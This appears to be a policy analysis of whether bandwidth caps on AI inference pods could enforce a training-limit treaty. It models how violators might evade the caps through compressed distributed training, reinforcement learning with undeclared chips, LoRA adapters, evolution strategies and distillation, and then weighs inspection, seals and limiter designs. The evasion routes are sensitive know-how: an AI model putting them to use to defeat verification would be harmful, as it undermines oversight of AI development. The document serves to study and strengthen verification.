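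Google designed its method mainly to keep training running when chips fail. The groups never wait for each other, but send fragments to a "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors, merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also promotes the method as a way to use idle chips wherever they are. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve low-communication training, whether or not anyone wants to evade a treaty.

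All of these runs are small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. It expected bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than finding enough volunteers with chips. A government or company that secretly trained on its own inference pods would already own the chips. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes for a GB200 rack, a single rack could repeat the whole Covenant run in about 19 days without using the network.

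### Pipelines over slow links

DiLoCo requires each group to hold a full copy of the model. SWARM parallelism, published in 2023, drops this requirement by running a pipeline over many unreliable machines. Several machines hold each stage of the model, and each can pass its activations to any machine that holds the next stage. If one fails or falls behind, the others at its stage take over its work.

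This method suits large models better than small ones, because the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the size of the activations as a model widens. But activations have to cross the network for every token, and they are harder to compress than updates because each error carries into all later stages. SWARM compressed them only two- to fourfold.

More recent papers claim much greater compression. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) add a small network before each boundary that compresses the activations into far fewer numbers, and another after it that expands them again. A few of the original numbers also pass through unchanged, which keeps training stable. They tested this and a rival method, Subspace Models, at about 100-fold compression on models of up to eight billion parameters.

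Both methods made the models worse. In the runs with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters, the ResBM models fell behind the uncompressed ones by 0.24 to 0.30 nats, a unit of prediction error, which means they gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average. The gap for Subspace Models grew to between 0.40 and 0.45 nats, although its developers had reported little or no loss of performance in shorter runs. Each result comes from a single run, but the growing gap is a reason to distrust short demonstrations.

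In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model over 16 older A100 accelerators in five American data centres, with three such pipelines running side by side. The typical machine could send 107 MB/s and receive 165 MB/s. ResBM compressed the activations 64-fold, and the system trained at about 65 per cent of the speed Cruz estimates for the same chips in one place.

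The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run shows that the system works, but it was too short to show whether the system would produce a good model. Cruz calls the compression "lossless", but that is hard to reconcile with the gaps in the ResBM paper, which Cruz co-wrote.

### A trillion-parameter model under four caps

A simple formula gives the slowdown factor when each pod holds a full copy of the model:

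Slowdown factor = (P × u) ÷ (C × H × T)

P is the number of parameters, u the bytes sent per parameter in each exchange, C the cap, H the number of steps between exchanges and T the seconds per step. If the result is below 1, each exchange finishes before the next is due and doesn't slow training, as long as the chips can compute and send at the same time.

Covenant's compression makes u about 0.027, so a trillion-parameter model would send about 27 GB per exchange. With 30 steps of ten seconds each, the pod would compute for five minutes between exchanges. The last column below applies this to a run of 33 trillion tokens in batches of 94.4 million, the figures for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The run would take 40 days without a cap.

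| Cap | Time to send 27 GB | Slowdown factor | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 2.5 days | 730 | 81 years |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | 91 | 10 years |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | 9 | 1 year |
| 125 MB/s | 3.6 minutes | None | 40 days |

Under a 125 MB/s cap, even a system that stopped computing during each exchange, as Covenant's did, would take only 1.7 times as long as it would without the cap.

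The calculation assumes that the model fits in one pod, which it would on a GB200 rack. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training state takes 16 TB, and SparseLoCo needs up to 8 TB more for its buffer and a copy of the starting parameters. The rack has 30.5 TB, including its CPUs' memory. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a real example of a smaller model, with 535 billion parameters, whose training state takes almost 9 TB.

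The assumption that receiving updates takes no longer than sending them is more doubtful. If 20 pods copied Covenant's arrangement, each would have to download the 19 other updates, about 520 GB in total. At 125 MB/s, this would take 69 minutes and slow training by a factor of 14, instead of not at all. With a thousand pods, the factor would be over 700.

A server outside the pods could merge the updates first, like Google's syncer. But different pods send corrections for different parameters, so the merged update has many more entries than any single pod's. If the server sent back between one and five bits per parameter, the range that Reddy found, the slowdown factor at 125 MB/s would be between 3 and 17. To get back to 27 GB, the server would have to select entries in the same way as the pods and keep the rest for later rounds. None of the runs described above tried this, though there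 is no obvious reason it couldn't work.

The calculation also assumes that quality would hold with many more copies than anyone has tried. A large data centre has thousands of racks, and Cruz argues that this type of training brings diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen copies. But a violator might not need thousands. If the model used 50 billion parameters per token, about as many as V4 Pro, ten racks at Lucid's assumed speed could complete each step in ten seconds. At half that speed, it would take 20 racks, about the number of copies in Covenant.

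More racks would not necessarily help. If they shared the same batch, each step would take less time, but the updates would be just as large, so at 10 MB/s the run would still need about 11,700 exchanges of 46 minutes each, or a year in total. The violator could use larger batches to reduce the number of exchanges, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token.

The effect of a bandwidth cap therefore depends heavily on how many steps pods can take between exchanges. If pods could work alone for about 270 steps and still use Covenant's compression, a 10 MB/s cap would not slow this run. Under a 125 KB/s cap, they would have to work alone for nearly 22,000 steps. Cruz considers it well established that DiLoCo remains stable at up to 500 steps, but Lidin and colleagues write that even 100 steps, as in INTELLECT-1, degrade performance.

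The evidence that these methods preserve model quality is strongest for those that reduce communication least. If Google's method sent four bits per value every 24 steps, training a trillion-parameter model would be 17 times slower at 125 MB/s. SparseLoCo would avoid that slowdown, but nobody has compared it with ordinary training at a large scale. A violator would have to commit to a long training run without knowing how good the model would be, although it could first test the method on smaller models.

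### Lucid's estimate for models that do not fit in a pod

Lucid claims a slowdown of at least 350-fold for a 60-trillion-parameter model, which is far too large to train in one pod. DiLoCo would reduce the traffic between complete copies of this model, but not the activation traffic that crosses the capped links within each copy.

Lucid calculates the slowdown factor for such a pipeline as follows:

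Slowdown factor ≥ t × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × C)

The inputs for its lower estimate are:

- t = 12,000, the tokens per second that one rack's computing power could train on without a cap, if the model uses 4 trillion parameters per token
- S = 16, the number of stages, which is the number of racks needed to hold one copy when the training state also fills the processors' memory
- b = 8 KB, the activations per token at each boundary, for a model 16,384 numbers wide with fourfold compression
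- f = 1/16, the share of pods that hold the stage a message is meant for
- C = 125 MB/s, the cap

Each token crosses 15 boundaries forward and 15 back, which gives the factor of 2(S − 1). Dividing by f accounts for the random router, which delivers a message to a suitable pod only once in 16 attempts. The result is about 370. It would be about 1,500 without compression, and about 7,800 if the violator could use only the racks' fast memory.

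The estimate depends heavily on whether an operator can put pods with the same stage behind one router. If so, f would rise to 1 and the slowdown factor would fall to about 25. Lucid's example is a run of 10^27 operations, which needs 110 rack-years without a cap. Ten thousand racks would take about four years to finish it at a factor of 370, but about 100 days at 25.

The estimate also depends on how much the violator can compress activations. Lucid allows for fourfold compression, and eightfold in a more speculative case. With Orion's 64-fold compression, the formula gives a factor of 24 with the random router and 1.5 without it. Judging by the ResBM results, that much compression would probably make the model worse, and the violator would need extra training to compensate.

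Most of the other assumptions favour the violator, as Lucid intends. The chips never wait for one another, nothing fails, and exchanges between copies of the model take no time. The assumed speed is an exception, because faster racks lose more time waiting for the network. Lucid assumes the racks achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, while Wojdyla reports 21.5 per cent for the 535-billion-parameter model on the same type of rack. At that rate, the factor of 370 would be about 200.

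The arithmetic in this AI-generated analysis is correct given its inputs, but nobody has tested the design. The figure of 350 comes from one set of assumptions, and other plausible sets give anything from almost no slowdown to several thousand.

### Which models the limits would hold back

The same formula applies to smaller models. The table assumes that each pod is a GB200 rack, that routing is random and that each token uses one-fifteenth of the model's parameters. The row for one trillion parameters comes from the earlier calculation, in which each pod holds a full copy of the model.

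| Model to be trained | Racks per copy | 10 MB/s | 125 MB/s | 125 MB/s with 64-fold activation compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | 9 | None | None |
| 6 trillion | 2 | 310 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 930 | 75 | 5 |
| 60 trillion | 16 | 4,600 | 370 | 24 |

Lucid's cap would therefore do little to stop a developer from training another model like V4 Pro, but could seriously delay one several times larger than the models its pods serve. Lowering the cap to 10 MB/s would make the larger runs impractical and lengthen the trillion-parameter run from weeks to a year. Only a cap near 125 KB/s would stop training at every size that needs more than one rack, but a busy GB200 rack could not serve text under that cap.

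Smaller pods could each train only smaller models, but even a pod with just enough memory to serve a model could train one about an eighth as large.

The newer Vera Rubin rack can hold the training state of a six-trillion-parameter model, so the violator would no longer need a pipeline and could send Covenant-style updates of about 164 GB each. With 30 ten-second steps between exchanges, a 125 MB/s limit would slow training by a factor of about 4 instead of 25.

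Training methods have improved quickly too. Late in 2024, INTELLECT-1 reduced communication about 400-fold compared with exchanging full-precision gradients at every step. About 15 months later, Covenant achieved a 4,400-fold reduction on a model seven times as large. Another elevenfold improvement would cancel the ninefold slowdown at 10 MB/s, but cancelling the slowdown at 125 KB/s would take nearly three such improvements. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power behind internet training runs has also grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Whoever sets a cap will probably need to lower it within a year or two, even though faster chips will give operators reasons to ask for more bandwidth.

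## Training that consists mostly of inference

Pods that pretrain a model together have to exchange updates that cover much of the model, even if they compress those updates well. Reinforcement learning avoids most of this traffic, because pods can spend nearly all their time generating rollouts, and a rollout is usually only text. The strongest objection to the proposal is therefore that the limits might block pretraining across pods but still allow reinforcement learning, which developers use more every year.

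### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that pretraining uses a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning every update changes the model, so the accelerators have to keep generating new rollouts.

*RollPacker* (2025) found that rollouts took about 70 per cent of the time in each training step, updating the model took 21 to 23 per cent, and scoring took the rest. Its measurements covered mathematics, programming and tasks marked by another model. *SortedRL* (2026) also reports 70 per cent for rollouts, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With the same maximum length, *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84 per cent for a programming model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model. It found more than 95 per cent when answers could reach 32,000 tokens. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*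 (2026) reports that rollouts took at least half the time for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

The share of training time spent on rollouts depends on the task as much as on the model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the short first stage, updates took 41 per cent of the time and rollouts took 23 per cent. In the second stage, which involved long chains of reasoning, rollouts took 87 per cent.

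These are shares of time, and they overstate how much computing the rollouts need. Usually, the update can't start until the longest answer is finished. Three quarters of the answers in the *RollPacker* tests were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000. *History Rhymes* found that the first accelerator to finish sat idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. Better scheduling would therefore reduce the rollouts' share. About 80 per cent seems fair for current methods, and 95 per cent is possible for very long tasks.

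Developers also have an ordinary commercial reason to generate rollouts on the machines that serve customers. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents whose rollouts account for more than 70 per cent of training time.

Companies publish little about what share of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as running "at pretraining scale". DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model puts the budget for post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. The amount seems to be growing. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, compares post-training now to pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for many research groups.

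### Undeclared accelerators

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a developer with 95 per cent of its accelerators in capped pods and the other 5 per cent at sites the verifier doesn't know about. The pods could generate rollouts, which takes little bandwidth, while the undeclared accelerators compute the updates over a normal fast network. The post concludes that training might continue at close to its normal efficiency.

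Updates took more than 20 per cent of the time in the *RollPacker* tests, so 5 per cent looks too small. According to the post, however, most rollouts teach the model very little, and the developer can train on only the most informative ones. The model usually attempts each task several times, and if it always succeeds or always fails, there is no difference between the attempts to learn from. In the experiments that the post cites, performance began to suffer when the researchers kept one rollout in sixteen, or about 6 per cent, so keeping 5 per cent would probably make the model somewhat worse.

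The 5 per cent is a guess. According to the post, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and similar assets had a median error of 15 per cent, but accelerators would presumably be easier to count. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project's planners expect to miss only 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and the optimistic end of their 80 per cent confidence interval is 0.1 per cent.

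The difference between 5 and 0.1 per cent determines how strict the network limits need to be. Undeclared accelerators train at full speed whatever happens in the pods. If U is the undeclared share and S is the slowdown factor inside the pods, then the slowdown for all the chips together is:

Overall slowdown = 1 ÷ (U + (1 − U) ÷ S)

This treats the two groups' work as if one could simply add it up, which favours the violator.

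| Undeclared share | Pods slowed 10-fold | Pods slowed 100-fold | Pods slowed 1,000-fold | Pods unable to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5% | 9 | 40 | 63 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 5 per cent of chips are undeclared, there is little reason to slow the pods more than 100-fold, because at that point the hidden chips do most of the training. If only 0.1 per cent are undeclared, slowing the pods further is useful up to about 1,000-fold. Beyond that, even perfect limits would only double the overall slowdown.

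Reinforcement learning changes the calculation because the pods can run the inference while the undeclared chips compute the updates. If the updates are the bottleneck, the slowdown is the share of the work that goes to updates divided by the undeclared share of the chips. The next table compares this slowdown with that of a run on the undeclared chips alone, assuming that new versions of the model reach the pods without delay.

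| Undeclared share | Undeclared chips alone | Updates are 20% of the work | Updates are 5% of the work | Updates are 20%, but use one rollout in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4 | None | None |
| 1.5% | 67 | 13 | 3 | None |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 13 |

The post's conclusion therefore holds for an undeclared share of 5 per cent, and perhaps for 1.5 per cent if the developer selects rollouts well. At 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning would be at least ten times slower than normal. Finding hidden chips restricts this kind of training more than tightening the cap on rollouts does, because a cap that lets customers' answers leave the pod also lets rollouts leave.

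Undeclared chips might be able to do all the training without the pods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Google had the equivalent of about three million H100s in 2025. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 5 per cent of that fleet could perform 10^26 operations in 19 days, 1.5 per cent in about two months, and 0.1 per cent in two years and eight months. The world has far more accelerators than Google had then, so the same percentages of the world's total would take less time.

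backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, calls the Anthropic figure bad news for agreements such as Plan A, which assume that the verifier can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. That is a fair correction, but a violator that could build even last year's second-best model in secret would still be a problem for the treaty.

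### Sending updated models to the pods

One reply to the objection is that pods need a recent version of the model to generate useful rollouts. If the fast path for loading models accepts only approved ones, each new version from an undeclared site has to come in through the slow, capped link.

The table shows how long it takes to send a pod a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The last column is for an adapter with 0.2 per cent as many parameters, at two bytes each.

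| Incoming cap | Whole model (1 TB) | Adapter (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 93 days | 9 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 67 minutes |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 7 minutes |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 32 seconds |

According to *SortedRL*, generating the rollouts for one step typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter model. The long stage in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 300 steps for the larger model and 400 for the smaller. If a developer sent the pods a complete trillion-parameter model after every step, 300 transfers would take four weeks at 125 MB/s, almost a year at 10 MB/s and more than nine years at 1 MB/s.

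The developer could send new versions less often and let the pods work with old ones in between. According to the post, a delay of several hours is probably harmless, partly because rollouts are getting longer anyway. With one transfer every ten steps, the 300-step run would need 30 transfers, which would take five weeks at 10 MB/s. Early training steps may also improve the model more than later ones. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, small models made about 80 per cent of their total improvement during the first pass over a set of mathematics problems. But it is uncertain how well a frontier model would learn from rollouts by a version ten or more steps old.

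The incoming cap therefore matters more than the outgoing cap for reinforcement learning. Pods that read images or control robots are the easiest to misuse for it because, unlike pods that generate images, they need high incoming caps.

### Low-rank updates

The adapter column shows how a developer could avoid most of this delay. The usual way to make an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's parameters form large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

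New matrix = W + B × A

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains 268 million numbers. B has as many rows as W but only a few columns, and A has as many columns as W but only a few rows. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 16, B and A together contain 524,288 numbers, 512 times fewer than W. The saving is smaller for narrower matrices.

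Such a small correction can't hold much information, but reinforcement learning may not need much. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full training in their reinforcement learning experiments, even at rank 1. They attribute this to the fact that each rollout's score gives the model only about one bit of information. Their mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which would provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters. With two bytes per parameter, that adapter would enter a pod in 48 seconds at 125 KB/s.

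The experiments used small models and short tasks, and a long training run at the frontier would presumably need a larger adapter. Schulman and colleagues also found that LoRA performs worse than full training when a model learns from a large text dataset. LoRA is therefore currently a poor substitute for pretraining, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin list low-rank pretraining among the methods researchers should test against bandwidth limits.

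LoRA largely removes the protection that a cap of 10 MB/s or more would give against reinforcement learning. A cap of 125 KB/s would still cause delays of hours for a large model, but it is too low for a modern rack to serve text at full speed. Checking what the pods run would catch an unapproved adapter more reliably than measuring its size.

### Evolution strategies

With evolution strategies, the pods can stay up to date without receiving any parameters. The method replaces the backward pass with trial and error. Every pod starts with the same model, adds its own random changes to the parameters, and tests the result on a set of tasks. The next version of the model then moves towards the changes that scored well:

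New parameters = old parameters + a ÷ (N × s) × (sum of score × random change over all N trials)

Here a sets how far the model moves at each step, and s is the size of the random changes.

A computer can reproduce a long list of random numbers from a short starting number, called a seed. The pods therefore only need to send one another their seeds and scores, and each can then compute the new parameters. At 16 bytes per trial, a thousand trials produce 16 KB of data, which takes about an eighth of a second to send at 125 KB/s, so no bandwidth cap that allows inference could prevent this kind of training.

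Evolution strategies may not work well enough to train frontier models. A model with a trillion parameters can change in a trillion directions, and each trial gives only one score for a random mixture of them. Researchers long assumed that this ruled out large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters with only 30 trials per step, and did better than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. This surprising result came from an easy test, with short answers and an exact score. It doesn't show that the method could teach a frontier model to carry out long programming projects, or how much computing that would take.

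Evolution strategies matter to the proposal mainly because they need neither undeclared chips nor large transfers. They are currently a less likely route than LoRA, but harder to defend against with a cap.

### Synthetic data and distillation

A pod can also contribute to training while doing exactly what its operator has declared. It runs an approved model, and the developer uses the text that model generates to train another model elsewhere. This is called distillation when the new model learns to imitate a stronger one.

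In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning by R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47 per cent when it was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

Data on that scale is quick to produce. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set would contain four billion tokens. One of DeepSeek's production groups of 144 accelerators could generate that in a little over four hours. A single GB200 rack could then train the 32-billion-parameter model on it in about 45 minutes per pass, at the training speed Lucid Computing assumes. A trillion tokens, enough for a substantial pretraining run, would take one of those groups six weeks, or a hundred groups about ten hours.

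Distillation mostly passes a larger model's existing abilities to a smaller one, so it helps an undeclared site catch up but doesn't by itself produce a more capable model than the ones in the pods. It can go a little further if the developer lets a model think for a long time, keeps only the answers that pass a check, and trains on those. The trained model may then solve in one attempt problems that took its predecessor many. This resembles reinforcement learning with very infrequent updates, and the only traffic from the pods is ordinary answers.

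The treaty would need rules about who may train on synthetic data, because no network device could distinguish a synthetic training example from an answer to a customer.

### Small experiments inside single pods

Research on better training methods needs even less communication. A developer could run a separate small experiment on every rack and send out only the results. The post suggests that each rack could train a model of roughly GPT-3's size every few hours, which seems too optimistic. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take a GB200 rack nearly two weeks at Lucid's assumed speed. In four hours, the rack could train a model with six billion parameters on about 115 billion tokens. A model of that size is large enough for many useful tests, and a thousand racks could run 6,000 such tests a day.

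The value of these experiments depends on how much progress comes from better methods rather than larger runs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says many recent gains have come from algorithms. He expects progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. If he is right, limits on the size of training runs will become less effective over time.

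The limits would still obstruct tests of whether a method works at larger scale, but a violator could test its best few ideas on undeclared chips. Any method that halves the computing needed for a given model has the same effect as doubling the number of those chips.

A network cap does not prevent this research, because the research doesn't require sending large amounts of data over the capped links. Lucid's stricter design would prevent it in principle, but only if someone verified what software each pod runs.

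### How much progress would remain possible

The other main reply is that the limits would still block the pretraining of larger base models, which reinforcement learning starts from. How much this matters depends on how far developers can improve a model without replacing its base.

Training that consists mostly of inference, such as reinforcement learning, seems able to improve a model a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities, and o3, released less than a year later, scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than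 o3 but scored only 137.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's accelerated similarly in late 2025. On this view, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of coding agents in research, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

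Gains from a fixed base model may be smaller in future. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, and that improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive progress. Longer reasoning takes more computation for every answer, so a developer can't extend it indefinitely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes other training methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. If he is right, reinforcement learning will run short of abilities to draw out unless the base model improves.

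Pretraining is still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Blocking further progress of this kind would be a real restriction. But Radar Digital notes that measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, so it is hard to say how much a treaty would gain by blocking this progress.

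A bandwidth cap would also give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal for companies to limit their models' pretraining loss, and notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Companies under such a limit would have the same incentive, and could use the delay to find better training methods.

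Based on a very rough estimate from Epoch AI's measurements, reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the current pace of progress if it caused the whole acceleration in 2024. Limits that stopped all progress in pretraining but left reinforcement learning alone would then cut the pace by about half at first, and by more later if gains from the same base model run out. Better algorithms from small experiments would offset some of that slowdown. With only 0.1 per cent of chips undeclared and a low incoming cap, reinforcement learning on full models would slow down too, and most of the remaining progress would have to come from adapters, distillation and small-scale research. Progress would probably be fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score millions of attempts without human help.

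## How a verifier could check the network

A bandwidth cap restricts only the AI chips behind it, so an inspection must start by counting them. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators report their chips, and that inspectors then count them and install cameras to make sure none leave the site. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, while a developer can train a model across many small sites.

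### The first visit

The operator would also declare which racks form each pod, what the pod is for, what storage it has and where every cable goes. A hall of 1,000 GB300 racks has 72,000 accelerators in 18,000 trays. If the operator has removed the backend network, inspectors should find 72,000 backend adapters with nothing plugged in and 18,000 frontend adapters cabled to a limiter, the device that enforces the cap. Inspectors also have to trace the management cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left these out of their test and note that a complete monitor would cover them.

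Checking inside the servers takes more effort. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests several levels of inspection. Inspectors can check most pods from the outside while the pods keep running. Opening a server causes downtime but exposes undeclared parts, such as extra drives. X-rays show whether a component matches a reference sample. In the most suspicious cases, inspectors can remove hardware and dismantle it completely.

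Inspectors can't open everything, so they choose racks at random. If a share p of the racks has a hidden flaw, and inspectors find the flaw whenever they check an affected rack, then the chance of finding at least one in n checks is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of racks altered | 10 racks checked | 50 racks checked | 150 racks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |
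| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |

If hidden links let them avoid the cap, as few as 20 racks, or 2 per cent of the hall, could train another trillion-parameter model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about 40 days. Inspectors who opened ten racks a month would make one or two visits in that time and have at best a one-in-three chance of catching the run. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to open nearly four racks a day. Random sampling works well against large violations, but to catch a small, fast one, inspectors need signs that are visible from the outside or traces they can find later.

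The formula also assumes that a check never misses anything. MIRI is unsure whether even complete dismantling would reliably expose a part that a state's agents altered during manufacture. Destroying ten racks to check them would cost $40 million at the study's price of $4 million per rack.

### Seals, cameras and return visits

Seals let inspectors rely on an earlier inspection because they show whether anyone has opened a rack since, though they don't prevent it. For the verifier's own devices, MIRI suggests casting the electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors record the particles' positions, so a forger would have to reproduce the same random pattern. A tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled up through the floor.

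Between surprise visits, cameras would watch the cables and the switch that opens the fast connection for loading models. Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring the supply of networking equipment, because an operator could otherwise swap in a cable that looks like the approved slow one but carries more data.

Repairs are likely to cause the most trouble. Accelerators fail often, so technicians would have to break seals regularly, and every repair would be a chance to add unauthorised hardware. Operators could keep spare trays that inspectors had already checked and sealed, and inspectors could examine each failed tray before it left the building. This would be slower than ordinary maintenance, and operators would need more spares.

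The technicians are also a source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Rewiring hundreds of racks would involve many people, but a government might be able to alter 20 with a small, trusted team.

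### Who controls the limiter

There are several places to enforce a cap, and they differ in whom each side has to trust.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What the operator has to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the operator's servers | The operator's machines and staff | The verifier's program | Working prototype |
| Programmable network cards | The card's maker and the lock on its software | The card's maker and the verifier's settings | Working prototype |
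| Separate devices in series, one from each side | Its own device, the seals and the cameras | Its own device, and limits on what the other device can do | Design |
| Limits built into chips | The chip's design, factory and tamper protection | The same, and the absence of a hidden off switch | Research |

Software monitoring would take the least work to set up. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy a simple monitor and limiter in a couple of person-weeks, but they call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the machines that measure and report the traffic. It could still help a company show good faith to its own government, but it would give a rival state almost no assurance beyond the operator's word.

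A programmable network card is harder to falsify because the data processing unit in each GB300 tray has its own processor, which can run the limit separately from the software on the tray's main computers. The verifier would still need a lock that let the card run only approved software, and the operator would have the card in its building, with unlimited time to attack the lock. Both sides would also have to trust NVIDIA, the American company that makes the card. A Chinese operator might suspect that the cards an American inspector relied on were being used for spying.

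Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield, built a prototype of this kind in 2026 that uses data processing units to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard its success as further evidence that the method is viable, but they give no speeds and mention no attempts to defeat it. The prototype is therefore evidence that existing units can enforce a cap, but not that they can do so against an operator who wants to break it.

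Per-tray limits suit some machines better than others. In a GB300 rack, NVLink joins all 18 trays, so the accelerators can pool the trays' outside connections. A cap of 125 KB/s per tray would give the rack 2.25 MB/s. To hold the rack to 1 MB/s, each tray's card would have to stay below about 56 KB/s, even when the other trays were sending nothing. A single limiter for the rack would avoid dividing the allowance between trays, as long as no cable bypassed it. The cards can't restrict the four backend adapters in the same tray, so someone still has to disconnect those.

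If the operator and the verifier each use their own device, neither needs to trust the other's electronics. Lucid Computing's arrangement puts two limiters in series, so the cap holds if the verifier's device works, even if the operator's does not. The operator can encrypt the traffic before it reaches the verifier's limiter, which only has to count bytes and hold back any excess.

The operator also has to check what the verifier's device sends to the verifier. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes a method for network taps that would also work for limiters. The operator puts an optical splitter, a passive part that diverts some of the light in a fibre, on the device's outgoing cable. The operator can then read every bit the verifier receives and recompute the report to confirm that it contains only what the two sides agreed.

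This arrangement avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the tap a critical point of failure for both parties and warns that trust in silicon is hard to establish. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and in a forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, he argues that both sides need to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect, and that everything else can rely on repeated calculation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

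Bandwidth caps suit verification because the part that limits the traffic can be very simple. An early version of Ethernet, for example, carries at most 1.25 MB/s, and an inspector can test a physically slow link more easily than a fast one throttled by software. The fast path for loading models would still need more complicated equipment.

Limits inside the chips would need the fewest visits in the long run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers designs built into new accelerators or added to existing ones, including a repurposed network adapter. In the general scheme, a secure processor beside each accelerator controls which other chips the accelerator can exchange data with, and an enclosure can destroy the accelerator if it detects tampering. But O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attacks by states, privacy, and support for varied chips and networks as open problems.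 Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

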